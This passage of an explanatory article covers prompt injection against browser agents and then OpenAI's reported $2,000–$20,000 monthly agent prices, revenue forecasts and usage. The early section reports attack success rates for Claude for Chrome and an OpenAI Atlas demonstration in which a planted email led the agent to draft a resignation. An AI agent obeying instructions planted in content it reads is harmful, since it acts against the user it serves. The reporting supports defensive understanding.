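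The article's influence on safety researchers is much harder to trace, and the most pointed criticism of agents had other sources. Willison based his launch-day doubts on OpenAI's own description of its defenses, and Rehberger tested the product. In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). His argument doesn't mention The Information or depend on Palazzolo's article. OpenAI's system card came out 16 days after the article and listed prompt injection as one of three main areas of risk, but the testing it describes must have begun before the article appeared. The card is good evidence that the worry about prompt injection was real, but OpenAI did not say in it that the worry had delayed the launch.

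The article's distinctive contribution was linking a known security problem to a company's release date. This is some evidence, though fairly weak, that a leading lab will hold back a product over a safety problem even after a competitor has released its own. It is weak because it rests on insiders' accounts and because OpenAI released the agent that same month with the problem unsolved.

### The problem after Operator

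Anthropic published its own measurements in August 2025, while testing Claude for Chrome, an agent that works in the user's browser. Willison reported that 23.6 percent of attacks succeeded across 123 test cases when Claude acted without asking for approval, and that new safeguards reduced this to 11.2 percent, which he called "still a catastrophic failure rate". At that rate, an attacker with ten independent tries would have about a 70 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic's 23.6 percent is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 23 percent, because the companies used different attacks.

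In December 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, according to Particle News' *OpenAI says prompt injection is a lasting threat to AI browsers*. The statement concerned Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI had trained a language model to attack the agent, then trained the agent to resist the new classes of attack the model found. In one demonstration, a planted email caused the agent to draft a resignation message on the user's behalf. After OpenAI updated the agent, it flagged the email instead. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to try to make such attacks rarer and less damaging.

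OpenAI later scheduled Atlas to close on 9 August 2026, as the newsletter WhatTheAI noted on 7 August. Google and Anthropic were still warning about prompt injection in late 2026.

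## The report of OpenAI agents at up to $20,000 a month

On 5 March 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI planned to offer agents costing up to $20,000 a month. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had released Operator to subscribers paying $200 a month. The article, by Stephanie Palazzolo and Cory Weinberg, appeared in AI Agenda. It contributed to arguments about timelines, estimates of when AI systems will reach given abilities, such as doing a skilled worker's job. The top prices were in the range of professional salaries, so some readers took them as a sign of what OpenAI expected its agents to do.

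### Three price levels

Palazzolo and Weinberg described three price tiers for agents. Slashdot's *OpenAI Plots Charging $20,000 a Month For PhD-Level Agents* and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly prepares to launch AI agents with monthly fees* summarize them in nearly the same terms. The last column below shows how many agents a customer could rent for a year with $3 billion, the amount the Japanese technology group SoftBank had reportedly committed to OpenAI's agents for 2025.

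| Price per month | Intended use | Price per year | Agents that $3 billion rents for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | "High-income knowledge workers", for tasks such as evaluating sales leads | $24,000 | 125,000 |
| $10,000 | Software development | $120,000 | 25,000 |
| $20,000 | PhD-level research | $240,000 | 12,500 |

The Information's earlier agent stories relied on people who knew the products, but this one relied at least partly on what OpenAI had told investors, whom a company wants to impress. The Decoder attributes the whole plan to information shared with investors. Slashdot mentions investors only in connection with OpenAI's expectation that agents could eventually bring in 20 to 25 percent of its revenue, so it is unclear whether they had also seen the prices. Neither summary gives a launch date.

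SoftBank Group (2025) had already announced on 3 February 2025 that it would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's "solutions" across its companies. Part of the money was for Cristal intelligence, a planned system for building agents on a company's own data, and part was for existing tools such as ChatGPT Enterprise. The pledge was therefore not for agents alone, although The Decoder's summary suggests it was.

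### The forecast behind the prices

The Information published a better-sourced follow-up on 23 April, based on documents it had seen. OpenAI had told some current and potential investors that it expected sales of $125 billion in 2029 and $174 billion in 2030, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Forecasts Revenue Topping $125 Billion in 2029* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion* reproduced a table forecasting that agents would bring in about $3 billion of $13 billion in 2025 and about $28 billion of $125 billion in 2029. Those are 23 and 22 percent of revenue, which fits the March report.

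SoftBank's pledge alone would have covered roughly the entire agent forecast for 2025, except that SoftBank also meant to spend some of the money on other products. The 2029 forecast of $28 billion was much more ambitious. To earn that much, OpenAI would have to rent out about 117,000 agents all year at the highest price, or 1.17 million at the lowest.

In *Reality Check*, a furious newsletter essay from April 2025, Zitron argued that OpenAI had no agent it could sell on anything like this scale and that SoftBank looked like the only real customer. As evidence, he cited The Information's own recent reporting that Operator struggled to compare financial products and got stuck on pop-ups and logins. He also accused the outlet of accepting OpenAI's numbers uncritically, and wrote that even reporting them neutrally amounts to endorsing them. I don't think that follows, and Zitron himself needed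 the report to criticize the forecast.

John Battelle, another technology writer, compared the forecast with the growth of earlier companies and called it "fantasy". In Battelle Media's *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*, he calculated that OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by more than 100 percent a year for five years. Google averaged just over 70 percent in the five years from 2003, Facebook nearly 50 percent and Apple 39 percent. Battelle's target of $129 billion is slightly wrong, but the error makes little difference to the growth rate.

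### What people read into the prices

Sam Altman had already encouraged high expectations for agents before the March report. In January 2025 he wrote that the first agents could join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies", as The Information later recalled. On 19 January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that a top company, possibly OpenAI, would announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents" in the coming weeks. In Axios' example, a user asks for new payment software and the agent designs, tests and delivers it. Axios' sources in the US government and at AI companies said that progress was exceeding projections.

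Operator, which OpenAI released four days later, was much less capable than that. Still, the prices reported in March seemed to fit the same account. The New York Sun's *OpenAI To Charge $20,000 a Month for AI Agents* described virtual employees that would replace people in more complex jobs, and The Decoder wrote of direct replacements for highly paid specialists. On this reading, OpenAI would plan to charge $240,000 a year for an agent only if it expected the agent to do a skilled employee's work fairly soon.

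The details in the report only partly support this. According to The Decoder, the $10,000 agent would assist experienced programmers. A customer would then pay for the agent on top of the programmer's salary, which makes sense if the agent makes a good programmer much more productive, even if it doesn't replace anyone.

Other people thought the talk of PhDs was mostly hype. Axios itself had warned that investors have reason to exaggerate small advances, and it quoted OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that "plenty of unsolved research problems" remained. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, called the Axios story "rather breathless". He also quoted Altman's complaint that hype on Twitter was "out of control". Less than three weeks before making that complaint, Altman had hinted on Twitter that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, might be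 near.

One Slashdot commenter suggested that the price was a kind of marketing, because people would argue about the cost and not challenge the claim of PhD-level intelligence. Another put a postdoctoral researcher's salary at $60,000 to $120,000 a year, so the agent's annual price of $240,000 would pay for two to four people. A third replied that benefits, office space and other overheads can more than double the cost of an employee. If they double it, the agent costs as much as one well-paid postdoc or two poorly paid ones, which is a reasonable price if it can do the job.

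A third commenter, who had lost an excellent lab technician, found ChatGPT almost as good as the technician at tracking down papers to support a hypothesis, and about a hundred times faster. But finding papers is one of many tasks in a research job, and the commenter was already using an ordinary ChatGPT model for it.

Raconteur, a business publication, said many PhD-level researchers earn about $20,000 a year. That sounds more like a doctoral student's stipend than a salary, and at that rate the agent would cost as much as twelve students. Raconteur also asked business people what would justify the price. Andreas Vermeulen, head of AI at the software company Avantra, wanted proof that an agent was worth more than $200,000 a month, ten times its price, before committing to it. Nirav Chheda, who runs a medical technology company, was more concerned about who would be responsible when an agent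 missed a legal requirement, and he would not try one that needed constant supervision.

The April forecast also came up in the debate over *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, published on 3 April 2025, before the forecast was reported. *Comments on “AI 2027”* later cited the forecast to argue that the scenario was implausible. *AI 2027* had OpenAI's revenue reaching $140 billion in 2027, while OpenAI did not expect to reach even $125 billion until 2029. OpenAI's forecast for 2027 was $54 billion.

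People have used The Information's reporting on OpenAI's finances to argue for both short and long timelines. The critic's argument is fairly good, because a company raising money has little reason to give investors a low forecast. It is weaker against the scenario's central idea, that AI will greatly speed up AI research, because OpenAI may have left that possibility out of its financial planning.

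### What an intended price can show

Some of the $20,000 price may have reflected the cost of running the agents rather than their capability. An agent that worked on a research question for hours or days would need far more computing power than a chatbot. The Decoder noted that Altman had said OpenAI was losing money even on its $200 subscription, and he reportedly thought that 20 to 30 percent of those subscribers would have to pay more because they used it so heavily.

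OpenAI was talking to investors, and it would probably have told them about a high price whether it had already built an agent that could do a postdoc's work or only hoped to build one within a few years. The report is therefore about equally likely in either case, and it should have changed a careful reader's estimate of when such agents would arrive only slightly. A success rate on real research tasks would have been much stronger evidence, as would a customer who had tried the agent and renewed the contract.

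The report was better evidence about OpenAI's business plan. OpenAI was considering pricing agents by comparison with wages, while most software costs tens or hundreds of dollars a month. Harvard Business School's *AI Agents* recommended that executives view the prices similarly, as the cost of making staff more productive. But these were the prices OpenAI hoped to charge, and customers had not yet agreed to pay them.

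### What OpenAI sold in 2025

OpenAI doesn't appear to have sold an agent at any of the three prices, although its contracts with large companies are private. Its main agent release that year was ChatGPT agent, which it launched in July for ordinary paying subscribers. The agent could, for example, build a financial model or buy the ingredients for a dinner party.

Its usage peaked around the launch at four million paying users a week and fell below one million within a few months, Palazzolo and Sri Muppidi reported in The Information, citing one person with knowledge of the effort. The peak was about 11 percent of ChatGPT's 35 million weekly paying users, and the later figure was under 3 percent. OpenAI had wanted 10 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent. If that target included free users, who made up most of the 680 million total, the agent reached only about 0.6 percent at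 its peak.

The same person said people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose browser agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* added that the agent had problems with speed, reliability and security, and that some users didn't know it existed. The article also called the name confusing, since ChatGPT's other modes could already browse the web and write code. OpenAI turned to more specialized agents, such as one for shopping research. These are easier to explain and to make reliable, but further from the general digital employee that Altman had predicted.

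OpenAI halved its forecast for agent revenue in 2025, to $1.4 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* reproduced the revised forecast from the third quarter, with figures rounded to the nearest billion or so:

| Year | Agents, early 2025 forecast | Total, early 2025 forecast | Agents, revised forecast | Total, revised forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3 billion | $13 billion | $1 billion | $13 billion |
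| 2026 | $6 billion | $29 billion | $3 billion | $30 billion |
| 2027 | $10 billion | $54 billion | $7 billion | $60 billion |
| 2028 | $18 billion | $86 billion | $15 billion | $100 billion |
| 2029 | $28 billion | $125 billion | $25 billion | $145 billion |

The forecast total for 2025 hardly changed, because OpenAI now expected about $2 billion more from ChatGPT. The company still expected agents to become a large business, but about a year later than before and as a smaller share of a larger total. It forecast that share at 17 percent by 2029, below the range it had given investors.

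In mid-2025, between the two forecasts, Palazzolo and Amir Efrati argued in The Information that it was time to take OpenAI's "wild" projections seriously. They thought OpenAI could reach $13 billion in revenue that year even without the "guaranteed" $3 billion from SoftBank. Revenue did reach $13.07 billion, according to audited accounts that Zitron described in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* and the Financial Times verified. But SoftBank paid OpenAI only $867 million, less than a third of its pledge. OpenAI declined to comment on the figures, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026).

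Zitron was right to doubt that SoftBank would spend $3 billion, but OpenAI did reach its overall target, which he had also doubted. SoftBank was also slow to deploy the product, and in February 2026 it was still preparing Crystal intelligence, as it now spelled the name, for a rollout later that year (SoftBank, 2026).

Battelle's skepticism has held up less well so far. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in 2025, and by August 2026 the company was on track for $40 billion annualized, Zitron noted. That puts the $29 billion forecast for 2026 within reach, though most of the forecast growth was still to come. The Information, meanwhile, became more skeptical. In 2026, when it was reporting a revenue projection of $284 billion for 2030, one of its writers admitted that leaked forecasts "make for good stories" but asked how anyone could take projections for 2030 seriously.

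### Agents at $20 a month

In 2025, OpenAI sold ChatGPT agent as part of subscriptions that started at $20 a month, a thousandth of the highest price in the March report. The two prices are for different products, since ChatGPT agent was closer to the web agent in the February 2024 report than to a research scientist.

OpenAI later moved away from separate agents for separate professions. In 2026 it wrote that users "do not want disconnected tools" and that it was building a single "superapp" to combine ChatGPT, browsing and its coding agent, Codex. In his August article, Zitron wrote that OpenAI had let people on a $200 plan use $14,000 worth of tokens a month. Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. The $14,000 falls between the prices of the two higher tiers from March 2025, but OpenAI was bearing most of the cost.

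A price that is realistic at launch may not last long, because the cost of running a model of a given ability tends to fall quickly. If the price of an agent with fixed abilities fell tenfold a year, an agent that cost $20,000 a month in March 2025 would cost about $356 a month by December 2026. One Slashdot commenter predicted that prices would fall a lot, "possibly close to zero".
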